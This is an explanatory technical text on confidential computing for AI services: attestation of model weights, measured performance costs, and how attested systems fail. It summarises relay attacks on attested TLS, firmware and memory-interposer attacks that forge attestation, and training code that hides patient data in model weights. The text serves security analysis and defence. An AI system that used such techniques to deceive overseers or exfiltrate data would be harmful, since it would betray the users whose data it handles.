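1. The model's developer publishes the weights with a signed manifest. The hosting company publishes the VM's contents, including a startup file that contains the manifest's hash. The hospital's engineer checks the signature, examines the startup file, and calculates the reference measurement.
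2. The hosting company starts the VM. The processor and the VM's own software measure each component, including the startup file.
3. The VM checks the GPU's report and sets up the encrypted link.
4. A loading program copies the weights into protected memory, hashes them, compares the result with the startup file, and stops if they differ. Otherwise it sends them to the GPU.
5. The hospital's computer connects and sends a nonce. The VM replies with an attestation report containing the nonce and the hash of the public key that secures the connection.
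6. The hospital's computer makes the checks in the table above. If they all succeed, it encrypts the draft letter and sends it.
7. The VM decrypts the letter, runs the model on the GPU, and returns the answer over the same connection.
8. The hospital's computer confirms that nobody altered the answer on the way, and shows it to the doctor.

In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a service with most of this structure on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It ran Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, on one H100 GPU attached to an AMD confidential VM. The attestation covers the VM image and a policy that lists the hash of each software package (a "container"), the commands that start it and the storage it can use. A server normally processes several customers' requests together, which can slightly change the numbers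 in each answer, so the service used a setting that makes each result independent of the other requests.

#### Tying the weights to the measurement

Step 4 is necessary because the launch measurement covers only what the VM loads at launch. If the weights are inside a measured container, the container's hash covers them. But a 32-billion-weight model is about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and operators often keep files that large on a separate disk. The measured software then has to check the weights.

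Unlike a filter's check of its own hash on an ordinary machine, this check is hard to remove, because removing it would change the loading program and therefore the measurement. The program must copy the file into protected memory before hashing it, and then load that copy, because the operator controls the disk and could otherwise swap the file between the check and the loading.

A second method adds the weights to the hash chain after launch, as M′ = H(M ‖ H(weights)). The attestation report then identifies the weights directly, and one VM image can serve several models. With either method, a hosting company that substituted a quantised copy under the old name would fail the check, because its hash would differ.

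Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to attested software assures the developer that only approved software can open the weights, but it does not show the hospital which weights that software opened. For that, the hospital needs the hash of the weights and a signed manifest from the developer that identifies the model the hash belongs to.

#### The same code in two places

Identical programs have identical measurements, so a measurement does not show which copy of a program the hospital is using. Shiina and colleagues faced this problem because their service keeps a log of everything it sends outside the protected VM, such as a web search that contains part of a user's question. A dishonest provider could run two genuine copies of the log, both of which would pass attestation, then record the search in one and show the user the other. Each log therefore generates its own key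 pair, and users check that the model's service and the log they read have the same public key.

Researchers tested a logging system on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of exercises in which a model operates imitation shopping and music services. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched a log entry, and logging added 0.44% to the average time per task. The result supports their implementation, though they note that such tests are not a formal proof. They also assume that the hardware works and that users or auditors have reviewed the measured code.

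### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the performance of the same machine with and without protection. The machine had Intel processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they presumably have an interest in reporting a low overhead, but they also published many unfavourable results. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.

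| Workload | Model | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Median 1.2% less output, worst case 6.5% |
| Serving, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% less output |
| Serving, 2,048-token answers | MiniMax-M2.7, mixture of experts, 229 billion weights | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| Serving, 2,048-token answers | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8–3.6% less output |
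| Serving, 256-token answers | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 14.4% less output |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 41 billion weights | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 8 | 11% more time per step |

Their headline losses are 1–3% for well-configured serving and 10–13% for training. Both ranges leave out some less favourable results, such as those for short answers and for training with 8-bit numbers. Most of the serving results come from single runs, which they say can vary by about two percentage points. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, two single runs with the same settings gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The figures of 1.5% and 2.8–3.6% are more reliable because each comes from five repeated runs.

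Protection barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a single GPU, the main slowdown occurs when the CPU sends it work. Each instruction to start a piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a simulated model that needed 181 of these instructions per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program submitted the whole step as one prepared bundle, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

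With standard serving software, the processor reads the result back from the GPU after each token. The GPU normally works on the next token during this transfer, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the transfer to finish. This wait accounts for most of the 34–39% loss with Qwen3-8B. The adapted software moves the transfer to a separate worker so the GPU can continue. Asad and Grunseid found that the widely used serving programs did not yet include this change as standard.

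With several GPUs, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. The GPUs exchange a lot of data to process the user's question but little to produce each token of the answer. Long answers therefore spread the overhead of the initial exchange over more output, which explains the fall from 14.4% to a few per cent. Training exchanges data at every step, so its overhead does not fall in this way.

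NVIDIA has published measurements for Qwen3.5-397B on its B300 GPUs. Output fell by 2.0–7.5% with 1,024-token questions and by 1.0–3.6% with 8,192-token questions. NVIDIA calls this performance "nearly identical (up to 98%)", which omits its worst result of 92.5%. Asad and Grunseid tested the same model on eight B200s, with answers of only 256 tokens and some optimisations turned off. They measured losses from 1.9% for the longest questions to 11.1% for the shortest, which is broadly compatible with NVIDIA's results.

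Older or less carefully tuned systems can be much slower. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, the generation before Blackwell, and reported a throughput overhead of 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 at a time. Nearly all of this overhead came from the confidential VM and GPU, and EnclaveX itself added no measurable overhead. The model's small size probably increased the overhead, since a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short step.

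The percentages for Blackwell don't include the time needed to start the VM or check the reports. According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time step at startup and adds no delay to individual requests. Encryption also slows the loading of weights. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it reduced the speed of copying data to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, 64 gigabytes of weights would take about 18 seconds to load instead of just over one. The longer startup would hardly affect a service that runs for days, but it might affect one that starts a new VM for each customer.

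### Services that offer attestation

How much the hospital can verify on an attested machine depends on who chooses the software. The hospital can rent a confidential VM with a GPU, as Shiina and colleagues did on Azure, and install its own software. It then knows every file that goes into the measurement and can calculate the reference value itself. If it uses a hosted model, the provider chooses the code, and the hospital can verify only as much as the provider publishes.

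Shiina and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an existing hosted service and report similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which publishes its expected measurements in a public transparency log. An outsider can then confirm that the server's measurement is in the log. If auditors also compare their copies of the log, they could catch Apple showing one customer a different list.

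The published measurement is a hash, so the hospital can use it to detect that the provider has changed the code, but not to learn what the code does. To establish that, someone outside the provider must be able to obtain the software, inspect it, and calculate the same hash from it. Shiina and colleagues leave open whether users should do this themselves from published source code or rely on an independent auditor. With every update, the provider must publish a new hash and someone must repeat the inspection.

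## How trusted hardware and attestation protocols fail

Suppose an engineer has read the filter's source code, calculated its measurement and received a report that matches. The report is good evidence only if four other things are true:

1. The keys that sign reports are secret, so only genuine hardware can produce a valid one.
2. The isolation works, so nobody has changed the program since the processor measured it.
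3. The firmware has no flaw that lets the operator get around these protections.
4. The report comes from the machine that will receive the hospital's letters.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to violate each of these conditions. A fault in the connection is the easiest to overlook, because the report itself can be genuine.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Web browsers protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys and the server identifies itself with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the hospital's computer can also check what software the server runs.

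Some designs send the report in place of the usual certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two of these, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft submitted to the IETF. With either design, the hospital's computer can confirm what the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to another protected machine running the same software, and the report will still pass the check. This does little harm if the other machine's protection works, because the attacker can't read its memory either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore treats diversion as a threat only when someone can physically attack the other machine, but the attacker chooses where to divert the connection, so one such machine is enough.

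In a relay attack, the attacker's computer accepts the hospital's connection, opens a second connection to the genuine machine and passes messages between the two. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service keeps behaving correctly while the attacker reads the requests. The hospital could not detect the attack by planting dangerous drafts in every batch, because the real filter would flag them all. The attacker could also change the answers on their way back.

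#### Seven ways of tying a report to a connection

To prevent relaying, the VM puts a value from the current connection into the report before the hardware signs it. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined seven choices of value with ProVerif, a program that searches for message sequences an attacker could use to defeat a protocol, and found all seven insecure. The table combines the uses named in that paper with those listed in a later one, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). Meta's original design comes from the earlier paper, and its revised design and the IETF draft come from the later one.

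| Value in the report | Used by |
|---|---|
| Nonce from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's AI service, in its original design |
| Separate attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's greeting) | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's revised design |
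| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft |

Some of these choices are weaker than others. If the report contains only the nonce from the client's greeting, the attacker can send that nonce to the genuine machine and pass the resulting valid report to the hospital. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, because a TLS server must sign the handshake with it. The public-key check in the hospital's list therefore still works as long as the private key stays inside the protected VM.

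Sardar and colleagues think this is too much to assume. The key might leak through a bug in the server's code, or someone outside the VM might have supplied it and kept a copy. It might also be guessable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Some TLS software can use such numbers to seed the generator that makes its keys, so bad random numbers could undermine attestation as well as robustness certificates and privacy noise. The researchers do not claim that this flaw has broken any attested TLS product.

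#### Using a secret that the two ends share

A safer report would contain a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection know. TLS creates this secret with Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, both sides raise 5 to a private power and send the remainder after dividing by 23. The hospital picks 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The server picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. The hospital then computes 19⁶ mod 23, the server computes 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get the shared secret, 2.

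An attacker in the middle has to run a separate exchange with each side. If the attacker picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10 to both, the hospital gets 10⁶ mod 23 = 6 and the server gets 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5. A report containing a hash of the server's 5 would not match the hospital's 6, even if the attacker had stolen the server's signing key.

Timing limits what a report can contain. TLS uses the shared secret and the handshake messages, up to the server's last one, to derive the keys that will protect the hospital's letters. A report sent during the handshake is part of those messages, so it can't contain a value derived from those keys. According to Sardar and colleagues, such a report can at best be tied to the temporary keys that protect the handshake. They recommend sending the report after the handshake. The hospital's computer could then hold back its letters until it had verified the report.

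Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, instead attests that the server's half of the key exchange (the 19 in the example) came from inside the protected VM. It blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, and it works with existing applications and TLS libraries.

#### Affected products and their developers' replies

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The attacker must first extract the server's private key, for example through physical access or a side channel. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

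In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina replied for Cocos AI and accepted the finding. They maintained that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but agreed that its security should not depend on that alone. They planned first to tie the attestation report to the handshake keys, and later to look into sending it after the handshake.

Other developers have abandoned the vulnerable designs. By September 2026, the company Privasys had moved to reports sent after the handshake, the industry prototype's repository was closed to further work, and the IETF draft's authors had withdrawn it. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Their document is a working draft, but a security conference has accepted the underlying paper after peer review. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system but did not find the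 relay attack. Sardar (2026) notes that the review did not use formal methods, the kind of analysis ProVerif performs.

The catalogue entry has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor support for that conclusion, because the 7.5 is for an attack that OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) classes as complex and dependent on local access, and two of the most damaging hardware attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score.

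In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), whose company sells a competing design, attributes the flaw to how products tie attestation reports to connections, not to the hardware's root of trust. He is right about reports that contain only a nonce. But when a report also contains the server's public key, the attacker has to steal a key from the protected VM before relaying anything, so the danger depends largely on how well the hardware protects secrets.

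### Firmware that leaves memory unprotected

An operator may be able to reach protected memory without opening the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. AMD's processors keep a table that controls access to each page of memory. At startup, the motherboard's firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route data to memory. The operator controls that firmware, and a malicious version can leave the settings unlocked. It can then use them to stop the processor from setting up the table, while the processor still reports that protection is active.

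The attack lets the hypervisor read and change a confidential VM's memory. The researchers turned on debugging after a VM had passed attestation, so the hospital could have correctly verified that debugging was off and still been exposed afterward. They also forged reports that made a malicious VM look like a trusted one. The attack worked every time, and they confirmed it on Zen 5 processors.

AMD's threat model already treated the motherboard's firmware as untrusted, so AMD acknowledged the attack as a vulnerability. Its advisory lists firmware updates for the two previous generations of processors as well. Sardar and colleagues explain that AMD's chips derive the key that signs reports from a secret in the chip and the version of its security firmware. An updated chip therefore signs with a different key, and the hospital's software can reject reports from chips running older versions.

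But the hospital has to know which versions to reject. The ETH Zurich researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, about eight months before they disclosed it publicly. During that time, a customer who accepted only the latest published firmware could still have been vulnerable.

### Attacks that leave the measurement unchanged

A side channel reveals a secret through an indirect effect of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Transient-execution attacks, such as Meltdown and Spectre, exploit the traces left by instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then discards. Because neither kind of attack has to alter the program, the measurement can stay correct and the hardware can continue to sign valid reports even after an attacker steals the server's private key.

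Published defences often exclude these attacks. In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues assume that the processor works correctly and leave side channels, transient execution and physical attacks to other defences. A hospital that uses such a system still has to find out whether anything else on the machine protects against those attacks.

EXIA is meant to address bugs in the measured program. Even if the measurement taken at launch is correct, an attacker may be able to send an input that overwrites part of the program's memory and takes control of it. EXIA hashes every input in order as it enters the protected program. The hospital does the same with the inputs it intended to send, and a mismatch between the hashes shows that the operator added, changed or reordered something.

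This would suit a training run on the hospital's own X-rays, where the hospital knows every input, but not a service shared with strangers, whose inputs the hospital can't see. EXIA added 0.47% to the training time of a small language model with 124 million weights. When running two small image classifiers, the overhead was about 0.5% to 18%, depending on the model and how many images it processed at once.

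### Devices between the processor and its memory

A server's main memory sits on separate circuit boards from its processor, so anyone who can open the case can insert another small board, called an interposer, between them. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. In 2025, academic researchers published two attacks that exploited this repetition, WireTap and TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered attestation keys from Intel machines. WireTap targeted SGX on machines with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5, and to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

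Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, used an interposer that cost about $50. The interposer redirected memory accesses on DDR4 machines, which let the attack defeat protections in both SGX and SEV-SNP.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can write a report with any measurement, nonce and public key, and sign it on an ordinary, unprotected computer. The report would pass every check in the hospital's table until the manufacturer revoked the key. Unless the hospital checks which chip signed the report, the key can come from any accepted chip, even one outside the cloud company's machines.

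A 2026 attack called DDRop can forge attestation by making the processor read old data from memory. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google built an interposer for less than $200 that silently discards selected writes to memory. When the processor next reads one of the affected locations, it gets the old encrypted value. The value is genuine and decrypts normally, and the processor cannot check that it is the latest one. The built-in protection against restoring old memory contents therefore stops the hypervisor but not the interposer.

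The DDRop attack requires control of the server's software and a short period of physical access. On Intel TDX, researchers used discarded writes to page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach. They gained full control of protected VMs and could forge attestation. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also lists Scalable SGX, the later version of SGX for servers, as affected.

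The researchers published their design and code, and said that no simple software patch could fix the weakness. A fix would require the processor to keep a trustworthy record of the latest version of each block of memory. Intel's original SGX did this, but only for its small protected region.

Because of these attacks, the engineer should treat a valid report as weaker evidence. Earlier, she gave a cheating operator a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, so the report raised her odds that the operator is not cheating from 19 to 1 to 19,000 to 1. If she thinks a cheating operator with an interposer would succeed half the time, a valid report only doubles her odds, to 38 to 1.

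### Defences when the operator is the suspect

Intel and AMD acknowledged DDRop but said it fell outside their threat models because it requires physical access. This limit is reasonable for many customers, since neither an intruder in the cloud company's management software nor another customer renting part of the same machine can install a circuit board. A TEE still gives the hospital useful protection against both.

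The cloud company, however, has physical access to every server and already controls the software outside the VMs. If skipping the filter saves it $10,000, the price of a $200 interposer would hardly deter it, although the skilled work needed to use one would cost more. A hospital that suspects the company itself can't treat a report as conclusive, because the manufacturers don't promise protection against the attacks the company is best placed to carry out.

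#### Updates and revocation

A firmware update that repairs the flaw protects the hospital even from a dishonest operator, as long as the hospital refuses attestation reports from older versions. The operator then has to install the update or lose the hospital's business. But an update can't add a missing freshness check to the memory hardware, so refusing old firmware would not protect the hospital from DDRop.

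A manufacturer can revoke a key, after which careful customers reject reports signed with it. Revocation works best when many people see a stolen key in use, or when the thief publishes it. If an operator extracts a key from one of its own machines and uses it only to deceive its own customers, the manufacturer has little reason to revoke it. Even if the manufacturer does revoke it, the operator could extract a key from another chip.

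The manufacturer could instead refuse to approve any chip of a vulnerable type. This would stop the forged reports but also exclude every honest operator who uses the same hardware.

#### Keeping secrets out of main memory

Moving a signing key to a separate security chip makes the key harder to recover from memory traffic. Miladinovic and colleagues plan to use such hardware where possible to protect the private keys for Cocos AI's connections. The hospital could also design its jobs to keep confidential letters and scans out of protected memory, so that a successful attack on that memory would reveal nothing private.

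Neither measure guarantees that the right code ran. The hardware still signs its reports with a secret key, which an attacker might extract from the security chip. DDRop also shows that an attacker can make a protected program read old data without first reading a key. So even a design that keeps no secrets in memory has to protect the program's memory from changes if the hospital wants evidence of integrity.

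#### Custody of the machines

Physical attacks are harder if the machines are in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a machine provide both its measurement and proof that it belongs to a trustworthy organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. This would prevent an attacker from diverting the hospital's letters to a tampered machine in a private workshop.

*TEE Anchor* also presents this proof as a defence against relay attacks. It describes reports that contain the server's certificate as robust, but Sardar and colleagues consider reports tied to the server's public key insecure because the private key may leak. Guarded premises would prevent someone from stealing the key with an interposer, but it could also leak through a software bug or a bad random number generator, so a report tied to the connection's shared secret would still be safer.

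Proof of ownership does not help if the hospital suspects the owner. A cloud company can prove that a server belongs to it and then send its own technician to install an interposer. The hospital would again rely on the company's reputation, although it would at least know which company to hold responsible.

Custody of the servers gives better protection if someone other than the cloud company has it. For example, an independent data-centre company could keep the servers in locked cages, inspect them before sealing them and record every visit, while the cloud company managed them remotely. The cloud company could then use an interposer only with the custodian's help or by breaking in undetected. The hospital would have to trust the two companies not to collude, as it would if a second host repeated the computation.

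## What attestation does not show about a pipeline

If nobody can break the processor and an independent custodian keeps the cloud company's technicians away from it, a valid attestation report shows the hospital which code the machine loaded. But that code may be malicious, or its hash may belong to a program that nobody has reviewed. The platform may also give the code false inputs, and an earlier step in the pipeline may have gone wrong.

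### Agreed code that hides its training data

Suppose the engineer trains the classifier in a confidential VM with no network connection, using a training program from a developer she has never met. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed how much data such a developer could still steal. They assumed that software or hardware isolation protects the run, that the developer cannot observe it, and that the data's owner tests the finished model before releasing it. The stolen data can therefore leave only inside the model.

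Their simplest program trains an ordinary model, then writes compressed and encrypted training data over the lowest bits of each weight. The models stored each weight in 32 bits, far more precision than they needed. A classifier for newsgroup posts had 2.6 million weights, with room for 22 hidden bits in each. Those 57 million bits held 70% of the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for one trained without hidden data.

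An engineer who knew about this method could overwrite the lowest bits with random ones before releasing the model, since they hardly affect its accuracy, but that would not remove data hidden in the signs of the weights. To hide data there, the program adds a penalty during training whenever a weight that should represent 1 is negative or one that should represent 0 is positive. The researchers tried this on a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. They recovered training photographs with an average error of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the classifier was as accurate as before.

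The hospital might instead keep the weights secret and allow outsiders only to submit images and receive labels. The program can then add made-up images to the training data and use their labels to store secret bits. The developer later regenerates the same images, submits them and reads one bit from each answer. In the face classifier, storing a 50-by-50-pixel photograph at 4 bits per pixel took 10,000 made-up images, so 170,000 stored 17 faces. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%.

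This last attack is easier to notice than the others because it requires sending the classifier 170,000 strange images, which a service that limits or records queries might catch. It also reduced accuracy more on harder tasks, with a drop of 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points when the model had to recognise 530 different people.

An attested run of any of these programs would pass every check in the hospital's table, because the malicious code is part of the program whose measurement the hospital expects. Attestation does establish which program a reviewer has to read, but the reviewer could easily miss the malicious code. The penalty on signs resembles regularisation, a routine penalty that discourages overly complicated models, and many legitimate programs add artificial images to their training data. Song and colleagues point out that many users never read the code they run, and that a closed-source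 program may be impossible to audit. Reading the code also cannot rule out the undetectable backdoors that enter through its random numbers.

### Confining code that the user cannot read

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for running programs that train models and that their developers want to keep secret. The secret program runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can do, and the sandbox runs inside an SGX enclave. The user attests the sandbox and the standard machine-learning tools around it. Anyone can review these because they are public, and the user never needs to know what the secret program contains.

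Training goes through these steps:

1. The provider's program starts in the sandbox and may use the network to load its latest settings.
2. It asks for the user's data, and the sandbox cuts off its access to the network and the disk.
3. It examines the data and describes the model it wants to train. Trusted tools outside the sandbox compile the description, because a program that could generate its own machine code might use it to escape.
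4. It passes the data to the training code in batches. If several enclaves share the work, they exchange messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate, so the messages reveal nothing through their size or timing.
5. The enclave encrypts the finished model with the user's key.

Chiron's last step addresses the hidden training data. The model may still contain X-rays, but it runs only inside another enclave and accepts queries only from the owner of the data, so the provider cannot read the weights or query the model. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general remedy for a model that an adversary can query. Chiron would therefore suit a classifier that only the hospital uses. If the hospital opened the classifier to other clinics, the developer could recover the X-rays by posing as a clinic or working with one.

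The sandbox also leaves smaller leaks. The provider's program can vary the number of training rounds, and an observer can measure how long they take. Hunt and colleagues estimated that such signals could reveal dozens of bits. That is far too few to encode an X-ray, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular patient is in the data. Confinement also doesn't make the model accurate, so the user still has to test it on examples held back from training.

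Chiron's performance figures are rough. The processors it needed were not yet on sale, so the enclave's overhead was estimated from measurements on older ones. On CIFAR-10, training took 4–20% longer with the most favourable method of exchanging updates. For a larger set of 250,000 images, the paper's text reports a 16% slowdown, but its table lists a shorter time with Chiron (38.85 hours) than without it (39.83 hours). Chiron also could not use GPUs, because none had a trusted execution environment at the time.

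### Connecting a hash to reviewed source code

Suppose a reviewer has read the safety filter's source code and found nothing wrong. The processor measures the compiled files, so the hospital still needs evidence that those files were built from the reviewed source.

A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds are not reproducible, because a tool may record the build time or the folder name, or pack files in whatever order the disk lists them. Any such difference changes the file's hash. To make a build reproducible, developers fix the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, replace the current time with a fixed date, and sort the files before packing them. The engineer, or a laboratory she trusts, can then build the filter from the reviewed source and calculate its measurement. If the provider has added a line that affects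 the compiled program, this measurement will differ from the attested one.

The comparison of compiled training scripts in the Graphcore design works the same way. Vaswani and colleagues also have every party review the script and its settings first, so no hospital in a group could secretly swap in a script that hides the others' X-rays.

Comparing builds exposes a dishonest builder but not a corrupt compiler that every builder uses. If all the hospitals used Thompson's corrupt compiler, they would produce identical corrupt programs and conclude that nothing was wrong. Matching builds are better evidence if the builders obtained their tools independently.

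Few customers will rebuild every version of every program. A public log of approved measurements, like the one for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, reduces the need to do so. The hospital's software refuses any version that is not in the log, so a provider that wanted to give one hospital a special version would have to list it where other customers and security researchers could see it and ask for the source.

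Such logs usually rely on a Merkle tree, which summarises many entries in a single hash called the root. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only the root remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. Proving that the log contains a particular entry takes one hash for each level of the tree, which is only 20 hashes for a million entries, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

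A Merkle tree does not stop the log's operator from showing the hospital a different list, or an old one that omits recent entries. Readers can compare copies or, according to Shiina and colleagues, rely on independent witnesses who track the log.

### What the untrusted platform still supplies

Even a well-reviewed program depends on the platform for many of its inputs. The processor protects the program's memory, but the operator controls the disks, the network and usually the clock. The platform may also supply the random numbers, which can affect certificates and privacy as described earlier.

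#### Old data that still looks genuine

Suppose the hospital discovers that its classifier learned from scans of patients who had refused consent. It trains a new version without those scans and stores it, encrypted, on the operator's disk. The operator can then carry out a rollback attack by replacing the new file with the old one. The protected program decrypts the old file without an error because the file is genuine and was encrypted with the right key.

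Encryption and signatures can show who produced a file, but not whether it is the latest version. The program cannot rely on its memory to track the latest version, because it loses the memory's contents whenever the operator restarts it. It needs a record that the operator cannot roll back. Hunt and colleagues explain that designers of SGX programs used either hardware counters, which were slow and limited, or other machines that kept track of the latest state.

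In Chiron, the user has to remember the model's expected hash and send it with every query. The query enclave answers only if it has loaded the model with that hash. In the Graphcore design, the attestation report shows whether a training job is starting from scratch or resuming from a saved point, and if so, which one. The hospitals can check this before they release their keys.

#### False answers from the operating system

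Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file or allocating memory. Programmers normally assume that the results are correct. An SGX enclave contains only the program, so the operating system that handles its system calls is outside the enclave and under the operator's control.

When a program asks for unused memory, a malicious operating system can reply with the address of memory the program is already using. The program then overwrites its own weights or keys. Attestation does not detect this, because the program's code has not changed and its measurement is still correct. Security researchers call this an Iago attack, after the character in *Othello* who ruins his commander with false advice.

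Chiron uses a modified system library that protects against the Iago attacks known when Hunt and colleagues wrote. A confidential VM needs such a library less because it contains its own operating system, but that operating system still relies on the hypervisor for disk and network access. A program can check whether an address overlaps with memory it already uses, but it cannot tell from inside whether the clock is right. If the operator sets the clock back a year, an expired certificate may look valid again.

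#### Extra copies of the right program

An operator can also mislead a user during training by running two genuine copies of a program, as a dishonest provider could with the log of Shiina and colleagues. Chiron splits a large dataset among several training enclaves, which combine their results through a central enclave. If the operator secretly ran two central enclaves, the user might believe all the data had gone into one model when it had gone into two.

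Chiron's central enclave therefore sends the same random number to every training enclave. The user collects the numbers from the training enclaves and uploads the data only if all the numbers match. The central enclave also confirms that every training enclave is dealing with the same user.

### Linking one attested step to the next

Most steps in a pipeline get their input from an earlier step. Suppose a hospital uses one program to remove the scans of patients who refused consent and a second to train a classifier on the rest. The platform's operator could run the first program correctly, throw away its output and train on all the scans. The hospital would receive two valid attestation reports and a model trained on the wrong data, because neither report shows that the first program's output became the second one's input.

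*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that records these connections for federated learning. The design assumes that any participant, whether a hospital or the central server, may cheat. Checking each machine at launch is not enough in this setting, because the result depends on what the machines do in every round, and a machine that starts with the right code can still skip a step later.

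#### Signed records with matching hashes

Their system runs each task in an environment called an exclave. When a task finishes, the hardware signs a record with the hashes of its inputs, its code and its outputs. An auditor can then join the records by matching the hashes. This example of one round uses made-up hashes of two characters:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove scans without consent | All scans, 3f | Permitted scans, a7 |
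| Train at the hospital | Shared model, 52; permitted scans, a7 | Hospital's model, c4 |
| Add privacy noise | Hospital's model, c4 | Noisy model, d9 |
| Average the hospitals' models | Noisy model, d9, and those of the other hospitals | Average, e0 |
| Prepare the next shared model | Average, e0 | New shared model, 6b |

If the training record listed 3f instead of a7, the auditor would know that the hospital had trained on all its scans. If the averaging record listed c4, the auditor would know that the hospital had skipped the noise. Every hospital's training record for the next round should list 6b, so a server that sent one hospital a different model would leave evidence. This check would expose the attack on secure aggregation in which the server gives most participants an altered model.

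Guo and colleagues list five claims that an auditor can check from these records:

- Every task used approved code.
- Nobody changed the data on the way from one task to another.
- Participants added the privacy noise, and the server included every contribution.
- Each participant kept the same dataset throughout training.
- The training data had passed through the agreed cleaning program.

The auditor needs only hashes for this and never sees an X-ray. Each participant also signs its own records, so the auditor can tell who departed from the agreed procedure.

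#### An environment without secrets

Many attested systems send messages over an encrypted connection whose key is in protected memory. An attacker who steals that key through a side channel can send false results that appear to come from the genuine program. An exclave keeps no such key. Hashes in the signed record protect its messages from changes, and the key that signs the record stays in a separate security processor. An attacker who could read all of an exclave's memory therefore still could not forge a record.

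Each attestation record proves that the code produced the output at least once, but not that the participant ran it only once. A participant could run the noise program many times and submit the result with the least noise, unless the protocol fixed the random numbers in advance. A hospital could also invent its X-rays before training begins, and the records would show only that it used the same X-rays in every round.

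#### Measured cost

Guo and colleagues tested the system on Azure with four participants and ten rounds of training. They compared it with ordinary federated learning and with a simpler design in which each participant ran everything in one confidential VM. The table shows how much each protected version reduced training speed.

| Model | One confidential VM per participant | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
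| DistilGPT2, 88 million weights | up to 2% | 7% |
| GPT-2, 137 million weights | under 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT, 25 million weights | 6% | 7% |
| BERT, 110 million weights | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9, an image classifier | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet, a very small image classifier | not given | 29% |

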